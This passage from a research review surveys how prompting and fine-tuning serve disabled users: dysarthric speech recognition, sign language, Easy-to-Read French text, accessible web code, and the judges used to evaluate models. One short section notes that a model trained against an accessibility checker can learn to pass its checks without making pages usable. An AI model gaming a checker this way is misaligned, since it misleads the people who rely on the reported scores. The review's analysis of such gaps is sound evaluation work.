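A list of likely words, such as the names of relatives or medicines, is another easy aid. Alsayegh and Masood did not test word lists, and there is little recent evidence on their use for dysarthric speech. Such lists should help most when there are few possible answers, as with commands for lights and doors.

A language model can also correct the transcript afterwards. It might change "turn the chicken light off" to "turn the kitchen light off". But if the recogniser has turned "I can't take aspirin" into "I can take aspirin", nothing in the sentence indicates an error. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) also reports that earlier systems sometimes increased the error rate by "correcting" accurate transcripts. To reduce this, it gives the language model the recogniser's confidence scores. This corrector was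 trained on SAP transcripts, so the method does not rely on prompting alone. When Moure and colleagues passed a first transcript back to the models along with the clinical profile, the results did not consistently improve.

Stuttering may suit this approach better, because the intended words often all appear among the repetitions. *STEAMROLLER* reports a clear fall in WER on stuttered English when several language-model agents repair a transcript together. Fine-tuning the recogniser on the repaired speech reduced errors further.

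### Adapting to a group or to one person

Group adaptation trains one model on recordings of many people with atypical speech, so a new user can start speaking to it immediately. Personal adaptation uses recordings of the individual user, either to fine-tune a model or as examples in the prompt.

Much of Euphonia's early work involved fine-tuning a separate model for each speaker. *A Scalable Model Specialization Framework for Training and Inference using Submodels* (2022) reports an average WER of 14.2% for 128 speakers, who had each recorded about 2,150 phrases on average. Condado and Lobo note that in some cases Euphonia's personal models recognised short phrases better than human listeners did. The sound therefore contained enough information to recognise the words, even when people unfamiliar with the speaker couldn't.

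Condado has since shown that one person can do this at home. He read out 765 sentences in European Portuguese, a total of 3 hours and 22 minutes, and used LoRA to fine-tune Whisper on a desktop computer. Lobo wrote 100 new sentences for the test, which Condado recorded on a different day. WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4% for large-v3 and from 49.2% to 17.0% for the smaller medium version. The fine-tuned medium version was much more accurate than large-v3 without fine-tuning.

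Condado now uses the model in a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice, after an average delay of 1.85 seconds on a local network. Some remaining errors don't matter in the app because they sound the same as the correct words when spoken, such as "I scream" for "ice cream". The test covered one speaker reading prepared sentences, and Condado and Lobo have yet to make a controlled comparison with spontaneous conversation.

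For severe dysarthria, the evidence favours personal adaptation, though less strongly than one might expect. Condado and Lobo cite older research by Hawley and colleagues showing that small-vocabulary systems trained on one severely dysarthric speaker could outperform systems built for speakers in general. Results also varied widely among TORGO's severe speakers, and using other people's recordings as examples made recognition worse, which both suggest that personal adaptation helps. On a set of Euphonia recordings covering all severities, Agarwal and colleagues list a WER of 17.5% for an earlier group-trained model, 13.9% for their own model with 19 personal examples, and 11.3% for models fine-tuned on each user's speech.

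However, providing a handful of examples seems to help least with severe dysarthria, where help is most needed. Compared with that earlier group-trained model, Agarwal and colleagues' system with 19 examples made about 43% fewer errors for both mild and moderate dysarthria. For severe dysarthria, it made only 15% fewer, with the error rate falling from 31.3% to 26.7%, or roughly one word in four. This comparison is rough because the two systems differ in more than the examples. Severely affected speakers may need to provide hundreds of recordings, and speaking for hours can exhaust them.

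A personal model can also go out of date. Someone with ALS, for example, may have to record new phrases as speaking becomes harder. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (2022) compares unadapted, group-trained and personal models for people whose speech is getting worse. *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (2024) gives such changes in speech as one reason to add atypical speech to the standard recogniser's training data, and reports that doing so did not reduce accuracy for typical speakers. Group training with a few personal examples in the prompt is a sensible compromise, because the user can replace old examples without retraining the model.

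### Sign language

Sign languages are complete languages with their own grammar, expressed through the shape, position and movement of the hands as well as the face and body. Models have far less signing to learn from than speech. One of the largest training sets in recent research contains 6,600 hours of signed video, while Whisper large-v3 was trained on about 760 times as many hours of audio.

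General vision-language models can already recognise signs to a limited extent. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2026) tests them on WLASL300, where a model must name the single American Sign Language sign shown in a short video. Open models performed poorly when guided only by prompts. Commercial models did notably better, which the paper suggests may be due to their size and more varied training data. Open models improved when they had fewer answers to choose from or only had to decide whether a given word matched the sign, so they had learned something about signs, as CLIP had about white canes.

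Translating whole sentences is much harder, and the systems that do it are trained on signed video. Researchers often score them with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Uni-Sign and Geo-Sign were both trained on 1,985 hours of Chinese Sign Language, then fine-tuned on American Sign Language. They scored about 15 on How2Sign, a set of instructional videos. As a rough guide, readers often struggle to get even the gist of a translation with that score.

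*Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) describes a model trained on 2,700 hours of video in several sign languages. It did about as well as Uni-Sign and Geo-Sign without training on any How2Sign videos. In the main How2Sign comparison, it beat every earlier system, including one trained on the 6,600 hours. Performance therefore depends on the model's design as well as the amount of signed video. Single signs and whole sentences are different tasks, so these results can't show how much training adds to prompting for the same signers.

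There is a simple reason to expect instructions to achieve little here. A model first turns a video x into an internal encoding z(x), and then produces an answer from that encoding and the prompt c. If two different signs receive the same encoding, so that z(x₁) = z(x₂), then

p(y | z(x₁), c) = p(y | z(x₂), c)

for every possible prompt. An instruction to watch the hands carefully can't separate them. It could help only if the encoding contained the difference and the model was ignoring it.

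Sampling too few video frames can by itself remove the movements that distinguish one sign from another. In *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (2025), 17 models judged 96 videos of signs, each about 2.4 seconds long. Each video had about 120 frames, recorded at 50 a second, but the models received only eight. That leaves roughly a third of a second between frames, in which a hand can tap twice or change direction. In early trials, adding four worked examples to the prompt made little difference to GPT-5 and Gemini, which were already doing comparatively well without them.

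Prompting could be more useful where the situation limits what someone is likely to sign. A hospital check-in desk could give the model a list of ten common requests to choose from, which is easier than open recognition. The list would not help if a patient wanted to describe a new pain.

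## Easy-to-read text and accessible web code

A prompt can give a model rules to follow, but it can't restore a sound or hand movement that the model failed to detect. Written rules for serving disabled people already exist for some tasks, such as rewriting text for people with intellectual disabilities and building accessible websites. Prompting should suit both tasks, since a developer can paste the rules into the prompt.

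### The Easy-to-Read standard

Easy-to-Read is a European standard for information that people with intellectual disabilities can understand. It is stricter than plain language, which can still be too difficult for these readers. It also covers pictures and layout as well as wording. *Easy-to-Read in Germany* (2023) lists other people who may benefit, including migrants and people with low literacy.

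One Easy-to-Read rule is to use the same word for the same thing throughout a text. A passage from *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* calls the vessel both "the boat" and "the Nautilus", while a French publisher's Easy-to-Read version always calls it "the submarine". The adaptation also leaves out a lot. It calls the vessel huge instead of giving its length and width in metres, and it changes Captain Nemo's reply that he is "infinitely rich" to "Captain Nemo is rich."

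A text can carry the official European easy-to-read label only if people with intellectual disabilities helped to produce it. Prompting can't satisfy that requirement, so a model could follow every rule about wording and still not meet the standard.

In *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments*, Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues (2025) turned eleven adapted children's books into ETR-fr, a dataset of 523 French passages, each paired with its Easy-to-Read version. The originals average 103 words and the adaptations 46. The team used two of the books, with 53 passages, only for testing.

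To test the models on unfamiliar text, the researchers added 33 paragraphs from the 2022 French presidential candidates' programmes. France has required candidates to submit an Easy-to-Read version since 2021. The political adaptations are only 29% shorter than the originals, compared with 65% for the two test books, and more of their words are new. A model that has learned to cut children's stories by half therefore has to cut less and introduce more new words.

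This first study compared ways of fine-tuning and did not prompt a general language model with the rules. mBARThez, an older and much smaller French model, got the best automatic scores when trained with LoRA. Its ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many single words a text shares with the human adaptation, were 32.9 on the test books and 38.1 on the political texts. Mistral-7B, also trained with LoRA, scored 30.5 and 33.2.

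Three master's students in language studies also rated the two models' texts. They mostly preferred Mistral on the books, but gave mBARThez higher marks for overall quality on the political texts. Their ratings deserve little weight because their average agreement on the 36 criteria was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Rules, examples and training

*Facilitating Cognitive Accessibility with LLMs* (Ledoyen, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning directly, using Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The basic prompt listed the written rules, such as using short sentences, explaining difficult words and giving only essential information. Other prompts added examples from the training set, which a search program selected for their similarity to the passage being adapted.

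The researchers fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA and with MTL-LoRA, a variant that trains on several related tasks at once. In MTL-LoRA, the tasks share some of the small added matrices, and each task also has its own small matrix. The extra tasks were simplifying sentences and summarising articles, for which far more French data exist.

The main score combines three measures. SARI checks whether the model kept, added and deleted the right words, ROUGE-L looks for word sequences shared with the human version, and BERTScore estimates similarity of meaning. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

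SRB = 3 / (1/SARI + 1/ROUGE-L + 1/BERTScore)

SRB is a harmonic mean, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. With only the rules in its prompt, Llama scored 38.6, 17.4 and 70.3 on the three measures for the children's books, which gives an SRB of 30.7, compared with an ordinary average of 42.1.

| Llama-3-8B | Books, SRB | Books, length | Politics, SRB | Politics, length |
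|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 30.7 | 22% longer | 32.5 | 181% longer |
| Nine Easy-to-Read examples | 38.2 | 46% shorter | 39.9 | 11% shorter |
| Six examples from three tasks | 33.9 | 26% shorter | 41.5 | 5% longer |
| LoRA | 38.8 | 51% shorter | 39.4 | 6% shorter |
| MTL-LoRA with sentence simplification | 39.6 | 56% shorter | 38.9 | 8% shorter |

The written rules worked surprisingly badly on their own. Although the prompt began by asking for only essential information, Llama made the political texts almost three times as long, and Mistral made them four times as long. This may be partly because the rules tell the model to explain difficult words, repeat important points and give everyday examples, which all add length, but don't specify how much to cut. Adding examples of adapted texts probably helped so much because they show how a human adapter balanced these demands.

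Fine-tuning had only a small advantage over examples in the prompt on the children's books. Averaged over five runs, Llama scored 38.7 with LoRA and 37.6 with nine examples. On the political texts, it scored higher with the examples (39.6) than with LoRA (38.9), and Mistral did better with examples by a clearer margin of three points. This broadly fits the artificial-grammar experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, in which fine-tuning lost its advantage when the test material came from a different source.

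Ten French speakers (seven language-technology researchers and three linguists) then rated adaptations by four versions of Llama. On the children's books, all four versions met 89% to 91% of the applicable Easy-to-Read criteria. On the political texts, the version with Easy-to-Read and simplification examples in its prompt met 80%, ordinary LoRA 73% and MTL-LoRA 64%. The raters saw adaptations of only three passages of each kind, so different passages could easily change the ranking. They did not rate the rules-only prompt.

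Both remedies also relied on the same human adaptations, since the examples in the prompt came from the books that supplied the training data. The books' official label implies that people with intellectual disabilities helped produce them. The result therefore supports prompting with data from the target group rather than with rules.

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 2026 model would probably follow the instruction to be brief much better, but we can't tell from either study whether it would still need examples. Researchers are still working on how to word such prompts. *SimpCue* (2026) adds explicit linguistic cues to prompts for Easy-to-Read texts in Catalan, Spanish and Italian, without fine-tuning the model.

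### Learning from an inaccessible web

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for accessible websites. Many of their rules are more exact than those of Easy-to-Read. For example, ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. The ratio is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, each from 0 for black to 1 for white. Pale grey text (#999999 in web code) on a white page has a ratio of about 2.8 and fails. Changing the text to a darker grey (#767676) raises the ratio to 4.54, which passes and makes the text easier to read for many people with low vision.

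Because a computer can check rules like this, researchers can measure how often websites break them. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs a checker called WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites every year. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. The share of pages with at least one detected failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The web designer Matthias Ott points out that the same six kinds of error have made up most of the total since the reports began in 2019, and now make up 96% of it.

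A model that learns to code from the web will therefore train on many more inaccessible pages than accessible ones. The figures describe current home pages, not any company's training data, but older pages were hardly better: 97.8% had detected failures in 2019. Guide canes are scarce in captions, whereas buttons, links and forms are everywhere on the web, so the model has plenty of examples of them, though mostly from faulty pages.

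### Asking for accessible code

*Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce these faults. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B summarised the code of ten real websites, and separate copies of the models then wrote new code from the summaries. Two automatic checkers, QualWeb and IBM's AChecker, scanned the new code for accessibility violations.

The plain prompt didn't mention accessibility. A second prompt asked the model to comply with WCAG, and a third added correct and incorrect examples for dozens of rules. In the fourth method, self-review, the model checked its own code once. The fifth, FeedA11y, began with the plain prompt. A second model then used one checker's rules to report violations in the code, and the first model fixed only those violations, for up to three rounds. The researchers scored the result with the other checker so that the model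 couldn't do well just by adapting to one tool's quirks.

| Share of relevant elements with a violation (%) | GPT-4o, AChecker | Qwen, AChecker | GPT-4o, QualWeb | Qwen, QualWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human code | 42.5 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Plain request | 34.7 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| Request naming WCAG | 38.6 | 37.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| WCAG request with examples | 44.9 | 44.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
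| Self-review | 38.1 | 42.3 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| FeedA11y | 29.2 | 30.0 | 11.2 | 10.7 |

Even with a plain request, both models did better than the human developers, so they don't simply copy the average web page. They did better mainly on contrast and text descriptions of images. They did worse with ARIA, a set of code attributes that screen readers use to identify an element and its state, such as whether a menu is open.

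Naming WCAG in the prompt made the average result slightly worse. *Human or LLM?* attributes this to models adding accessibility attributes where they did not belong, which can interfere with a screen reader more than leaving them out. But the results were uneven across sites. On AChecker, GPT-4o's violation rate for the Flutter website jumped from 17% to 63% when the prompt named WCAG. Without that site, its average would have fallen from 36.6% to 35.9%. Qwen's increase also depends on a single site, Bootstrap. It is fairer to say that naming WCAG made little difference on most sites and occasionally made the code much less accessible.

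Feedback on specific faults worked better, at least as measured by AChecker. As measured by QualWeb, it helped Qwen slightly, but GPT-4o did slightly worse than with the plain request.

All of these methods except the plain request also require someone to ask for accessibility. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeA11y*, tried to remove that step after studying developers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Their extension makes Copilot suggest accessible code by default, points out relevant errors, and reminds developers to replace placeholders, such as a dummy image description written by the assistant. Prompting can't produce an accurate description if the model doesn't know what the picture will be.

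### Training with a checker

An accessibility checker can also provide the signal for fine-tuning. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO, the method that Smol-VL-BLV's developers used for navigation guidance. The model wrote six versions of a page for each of 6,800 requests, and training favoured those with fewer accessibility violations. The researchers didn't need a collection of accessible websites for the model to imitate.

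The reward for each page was

r = max(0, 2 − 0.1·N₁ − 0.2·N₂ − 0.3·N₃ − 0.4·N₄)

where N₁ to N₄ are the numbers of elements with minor, moderate, serious and critical violations, as detected by a checker called axe-core. A page whose only faults are five pieces of low-contrast text, each a serious violation, earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With seven such faults it earns nothing, and it would still earn nothing with 70, so the reward can't distinguish between bad pages and terrible ones.

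Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 300 new requests based on real web pages. They divided the severity-weighted number of violations by the total number of page elements, so the results aren't comparable with the percentages above.

| Model and method | Weighted violations per element |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, plain request | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with FeedA11y | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training | 0.15 |
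| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, plain request | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, plain request | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain request | 0.29 |

Feedback produced about three-quarters of the improvement that training did, but it needed an average of 4,584 extra tokens per request, while the trained model wrote its page in one attempt. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one.

Training reduced violations of some rules much more than others. Violations of the rule that all content must sit inside a labelled region of the page, such as the header or main section, fell from 894 to 143, while low-contrast violations fell only from 702 to 418. Putting content in the right regions is much the same task on every page, whereas contrast depends on the colours of each piece of text and its background.

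The trained model's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because axe-core supplied both the training reward and the test score. When Suh and colleagues used one checker for feedback and another for testing, much of the benefit of feedback disappeared. A second checker would have made Yoon and colleagues' result more convincing. Still, the model doesn't seem to have raised its score by writing nearly empty pages. The published totals imply that its pages had only about 10% fewer elements after training, and GPT-4.1 rated their appearance at 3.6 out of 5 both before and after.

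### Coding agents in 2026

Newer coding agents can build a whole website, run it and fix the problems they find. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. "Vibe coding" means creating software through plain-language requests, often without reading the code. The agents built 90 websites, each a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. The requests described the features but didn't ask for accessibility.

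None of the 90 sites was fully accessible. They had an average of 80 faulty elements each, and every site had some text with too little contrast. Yet 80 of the 90 earned a perfect score for following the request. The choice of model significantly affected accessibility, but setting a model to reason for longer did not.

The agents' records suggest that they had knowledge of accessibility. Among the runs with readable reasoning, nearly half mentioned accessibility at least once, but none of the 90 runs included an accessibility check. Checking the contrast rule takes only a short calculation, which these models could certainly do.

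Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the runs with a "Skill", a file of instructions and tools that an agent can load when needed. A general accessibility Skill raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1. Another Skill, with scripts for checking contrast, raised it to 92.6 and cut the prevalence of contrast violations from 12.5% to 4.0%. Using a Skill is a form of prompting that also gives the agent a way to test its work.

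No site became fully accessible even with a Skill, and the general Skill lowered the score for working features by an average of 19 points. Correct labels don't help a blind person use a meal planner's shopping list if the list has stopped working. Huq and colleagues recommend that agents run accessibility checks by default and retest the site's features after each repair.

It is hard to say how much the need for special prompts has shrunk since GPT-4o, because the newer study used different scores and much more complicated websites. The need clearly remains. It is less certain that fine-tuning is still necessary, since Huq and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models. The Skills' results suggest trying better checking before fine-tuning.

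### Passing the check

A checker can confirm that an image has a text description, but not that the description is useful. A bus timetable with the description "image" can pass axe-core's basic rule, even though that description doesn't tell a blind passenger when the bus comes. AChecker has a separate category for problems that need human judgement, but Suh and colleagues counted only definite violations. A model that receives feedback from a checker, or is trained to pass its checks, can learn to follow the rules without making pages more accessible.

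Code can be technically correct and still fail in use, and tests with screen readers can expose some of these failures. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes a test in which 96% of ChatGPT 3.5's code for web page features was valid, but only 56% was compatible with a screen reader. The model is old and valid code is a lower standard than WCAG, so the test is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

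Huq and colleagues included a small study with blind users, which confirmed that the faults their checkers had found caused real difficulties. This is good evidence that failing a check matters, but it doesn't establish that a site with no detected faults would be easy to use.

Readability formulas have a similar weakness. The French formula in the Easy-to-Read studies is

KMRE = 207 − 1.015 · (words / sentences) − 73.6 · (syllables / words)

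A higher score means easier text. "Le capitaine Nemo est riche" has five words and eight spoken syllables, so it scores about 84. Changing "riche" (rich) to "pauvre" (poor) reverses the meaning but leaves the score the same. One MTL-LoRA model scored 104.2 on the test books and the human adaptations scored 103.0, but this doesn't mean the model's versions were easier to understand. Ledoyen and colleagues left the formula out of their combined score for reasons like this.

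No people with intellectual disabilities rated the models' texts in either Easy-to-Read study, and Ledoyen and colleagues acknowledge that whether the texts are useful to these readers is untested. Even following the written guidelines perfectly would not show that the texts are useful, because, as *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) notes, there is little research on whether the guidelines work. In their first study, Ledoyen and colleagues propose asking readers with cognitive disabilities to rank texts by clarity and training a model on the rankings, but they have not yet done so.

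## Who judges whether disabled users are served better

The French Easy-to-Read studies lack ratings from the intended readers, which is not unusual. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* reports that many studies in its field use authors, students or developers as stand-ins for disabled users.

The reliability of a comparison between prompting and fine-tuning depends on who or what judges it. GuideDog's fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o on one automatic score but lost on another and in the human ratings. Blind and sighted teachers who rated school diagrams preferred different models. Researchers have used four kinds of judge.

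| Judge | Well placed to assess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled users | Whether an answer is useful to them | Often can't check the facts, and studies recruit few of them |
| Non-disabled proxies, such as sighted annotators | Whether a description matches the picture | May want different things from the answer |
| Model judges | Thousands of answers, quickly and cheaply | May lack the same information about disabled people as the model they grade |
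| Automatic text metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE | How closely the wording matches a reference text | Reward resemblance to that text, whoever wrote it |

### What blind and sighted readers want from a chart

In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), Lundgard and Satyanarayan compared the first two kinds of judge directly. They sorted 2,147 sentences about charts into four levels of content. The examples below describe a line chart of five technology companies' share prices.

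| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | The vertical axis shows prices from 0 to 800 |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | Google has the highest price and Microsoft the lowest |
| 3 | Overall trends and patterns | Prices fluctuate but rise over the decade, apart from a sharp drop in 2008–2009 |
| 4 | Context and explanation | The financial crisis caused the drop |

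The researchers then asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank four descriptions of a chart by usefulness, with one description for each level. Each blind reader ranked descriptions of 15 charts and each sighted reader five, so every chart received 30 rankings from each group.

Blind readers found Levels 2 and 3 most useful and Levels 1 and 4 least useful, while sighted readers preferred Levels 3 and 4. The two groups also disagreed about Level 4 in their comments. Of the blind readers, 63% insisted that descriptions should leave out the author's interpretation and context, and one wanted time "to interpret the numbers for myself". Of the sighted readers, 41% said descriptions should include this content, often because they wanted a description to tell a story, and only 4% wanted it left out.

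Blindness may not explain the whole difference, because the blind readers were also better educated on average. Their most common qualification was a bachelor's degree, compared with a high school diploma among the sighted readers. Readers also judged how useful the descriptions would be without having to use them for a task. 40% of the blind readers said the best description would combine several levels, which the ranking did not allow.

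Still, the result shows how a proxy could mislead a developer. Suppose one prompt produces chart descriptions that explain why prices fell, and another produces ones that give the highest and lowest prices. Sighted testers would probably choose the first prompt and blind users the second. Blind users' preference may be specific to charts, since most blind participants in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's study liked photograph descriptions that included names and terms from the surrounding webpage.

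### Metrics that reward familiar wording

A text metric needs no judges once someone has written the reference texts, but it can penalise a better answer. Suppose the reference for a street photograph is "A red car is parked on the pavement", and two models produce these descriptions:

- "A red car is parked on the road"
- "Parked car blocks the pavement two steps ahead"

The reference and both descriptions are eight words long. The first description shares seven words with the reference and scores 88% on simple word overlap. The second shares four and scores 50%. But the first is wrong about what a pedestrian most needs to know, while the second gives the obstacle and its distance.

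*Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024) found that scores from this kind of metric correlated more strongly with sighted people's ratings than with those of blind and low-vision (BLV) people. The ratings came from *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), in which 16 BLV people read Wikipedia articles and rated descriptions of the images, with four people rating each description.

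Other metrics compare the description with the image instead of a reference text. CLIPScore, for example, uses CLIP to measure how well the two match. This avoids unsuitable references, but CLIP doesn't distinguish descriptions from captions. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on Concadia, a Wikipedia dataset that contains both kinds of text, made it prefer descriptions, and that the resulting scores correlated with BLV people's judgments.

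### From eight blind people to an automatic judge

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim and colleagues (a different team from GuideDog's) tried to build VL-Guide-S, a judge for navigation guidance that would reflect BLV people's preferences.

The study paired photographs of streets and indoor scenes with requests a blind person might make there, such as asking how to enter a particular shop. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the requests, and 24 sighted annotators removed unsuitable ones. Several models then wrote directions in response.

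Six blind or low-vision (BLV) people rated a sample of these directions in face-to-face interviews. They judged how afraid the directions would make them, whether the directions were actionable, sufficient and concise, and how good they were overall. They wanted an overview before the details, and specific directions and distances instead of general warnings to watch out for cars. A second round, held online with four people, including two of the original six, confirmed the preference for this format and the mixed views on detail.

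Kim and colleagues then extended the dataset with ratings from sighted people. Because sighted annotators can't report how a blind person would feel, they replaced the questions about fear and action with questions about direction, distance, safety and invented content, which an annotator could check against the photograph. They kept the questions about sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. Twenty-five annotators scored 2,112 sets of directions, with two or three people per set.

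The researchers tested the automatic judge on the sighted annotators' scores, but trained it on GPT-4o mini's scores for about 1,570 other examples. Both sets of scores covered the same seven qualities, using criteria that the researchers had adapted from interviews with blind people.

Training had two stages. Kim and colleagues first trained a vision-language model to predict people's ratings of ordinary captions and generated images. They then froze the model and used its internal summary of each example, z, to predict the seven scores:

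ŷ = Wz + b

Training chose W and b to minimise

Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + α‖W‖²

where y holds the seven target scores and α discourages large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting. The judge outputs numbers directly instead of writing out its reasoning, so it is much faster than a model that explains its verdicts.

### How well the automatic judges agreed with blind people

Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ. If C is the number of pairs of descriptions that the metric and the human raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

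τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On a standard set of captions for ordinary photographs, CLIPScore reached 0.51, meaning it agreed with people on roughly three pairs out of four. On the BLV participants' ratings of directions, it scored −0.02. Most of the other existing metrics were also near zero, and the best, BLIP-S, scored 0.10, which is agreement on about 55 pairs in 100.

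The researchers also fine-tuned BLIP-S on 11,200 pairs of structured and unstructured directions to make an early, smaller version of their judge. This raised its agreement with the BLV ratings only from 0.101 to 0.103. They report better results for the final VL-Guide-S, which generally beat existing judges on ordinary captions and navigation data. But they acknowledge that its performance on their own navigation dataset remains limited. Much of that dataset also measures agreement with sighted annotators, so a high score would not show that blind people agree with the judge.

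### What a larger proxy dataset loses

Adding annotators from the same group makes an average more precise but doesn't make it represent a different group. If blind people would rate some directions at 3.5 and sighted people would rate them at 4.0, a million ratings from sighted people will give a precise 4.0. VL-Guide's thousands of scores depend on the preferences of eight people, seven of whom were men and seven of whom were aged between 48 and 55.

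The researchers also lost some of what those eight people said when they adapted the criteria. An annotator can check whether the directions mention a real lorry, but not whether hearing about it would make a blind person too anxious to cross. An average score hides disagreement, such as the BLV participants' mixed views on detail.

The proxies may also have weighted the criteria differently from the BLV participants. In the sighted annotators' scores, sufficiency correlated at 0.85 with overall quality. A chart caption in the same paper gives a correlation of only 0.33. This lower figure probably comes from the BLV participants, because the caption also mentions "nonactionability", a criterion from the BLV interviews. If so, sufficiency mattered much less to their overall verdict, though the two groups rated different directions.

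### When proxies are useful

Researchers still have good reasons to use proxies. Blind participants are harder to recruit, partly because the crowdsourcing platforms that supply large samples are inaccessible to blind workers, as *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* points out. Lundgard and Satyanarayan paid blind readers $50 an hour and sighted readers $10 to $12. Using proxies also avoids putting blind people in danger, such as by having them test a model's directions in traffic.

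Some questions, such as whether a description gives the right medicine dose, need a sighted judge. In their diary study, Gonzalez and colleagues sensibly had blind users rate satisfaction and trust, while the researchers scored accuracy. Sighted people can also improve the answers. In VL-Guide's second round, the blind and low-vision participants consistently preferred directions that people had edited, without knowing which ones had been edited.

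Proxies seem more reliable on visible facts and obvious faults than on tone, emphasis and what to leave out. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, found a similar pattern when 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated the toxicity of social media comments from 1 to 10. The disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average of 7.07, and the non-disabled raters 6.01. Both groups gave harmless comments about 2.5.

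### Testing model judges

Phutane and colleagues gave the same comments to four language models from 2024. The models' toxicity scores did not differ significantly from the disabled raters' on openly hostile comments, but they tended to be too low when the insult was indirect. The disabled raters gave 8.4 to a comment praising someone's fashion sense "even though you can't see", while Gemini gave it 2.6. Models could also score comments too high. Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word is a slur against people with dwarfism, while the disabled raters gave it 1.3.

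A model that is always too lenient could still rank two systems correctly. Gemini gave the lowest toxicity scores of the four models on average, but its scores correlated most strongly with the disabled raters' scores, at 0.51. The study may underestimate what models can do, because Phutane and colleagues defined toxicity and ableism for the human raters but not in the models' prompts.

Newer tests are more favourable, but they mostly use experts as the standard. In *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) had 19 vision-language models and 25 people rate 30 audio descriptions, which are spoken accounts of what happens in a video. Blind specialists helped design the rating criteria. One pointed out that accurate descriptions can be unusable if they overlap with important dialogue, so the criteria include timing as well as content.

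Three accessibility experts supplied the reference ratings, and they had to be sighted to check the descriptions against the video. A model or person scored two for matching the experts' rating, one for missing it by a single point, and zero otherwise. Do and colleagues then estimated each rater's ability, adjusting for how hard each description was to rate. The best models came about as close to the experts as the human raters did, but the models' explanations were less reliable and less useful for correcting a description. No BLV users supplied reference ratings, so the study can't establish whether the models' ratings match BLV users' preferences.

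Model judges also do well when they only have to check a text for specific content, which is why Panda and colleagues expected one to agree closely with trained annotators in their audit of image descriptions. Deciding whether a blind person would want a particular detail is much less precise.

Scores also vary between model judges. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), judges from four model families scored the same audio descriptions, and the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.74. Some judges consistently gave higher scores than others. If one judge grades the prompted model and another grades the fine-tuned model, part of the apparent difference may come from the judges.

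### Simulated disabled users

Instead of recruiting disabled people, a developer might tell a model to answer as a disabled person. Chen (2026) tested this in *Telling Is Not Seeing* with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, using published results from real people.

In one test, models had to read sentences as if they were each of 56 people with low vision. The prompt gave the person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and the smallest letters they could read on an eye chart. The models mostly stopped reading at about that letter size. But some people, such as those with damage to the centre of the retina, may recognise single letters and still be unable to read sentences of the same size. Using the eye-chart result to predict each person's reading limit gave an average error of about one and a half chart lines, and none of the models did better.

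The prompt contained some of the missing information. A simple regression using the same three facts partly predicted who would read worse than their eye-chart result suggested (correlation 0.38). No model's correlation was above 0.20, and none was clearly different from zero.

Chen's test with blurred photographs shows the problem more directly. At one level of blur, people named 59% of the objects correctly and Gemini named 61%. When Gemini saw the clear photographs with a prompt describing equally poor eyesight, it named 98% to 99%. The description had no effect in any of the 14 models Chen tested. Yet the models did have information about impaired vision, because they could estimate fairly well how blur would affect people when Chen asked for a prediction.

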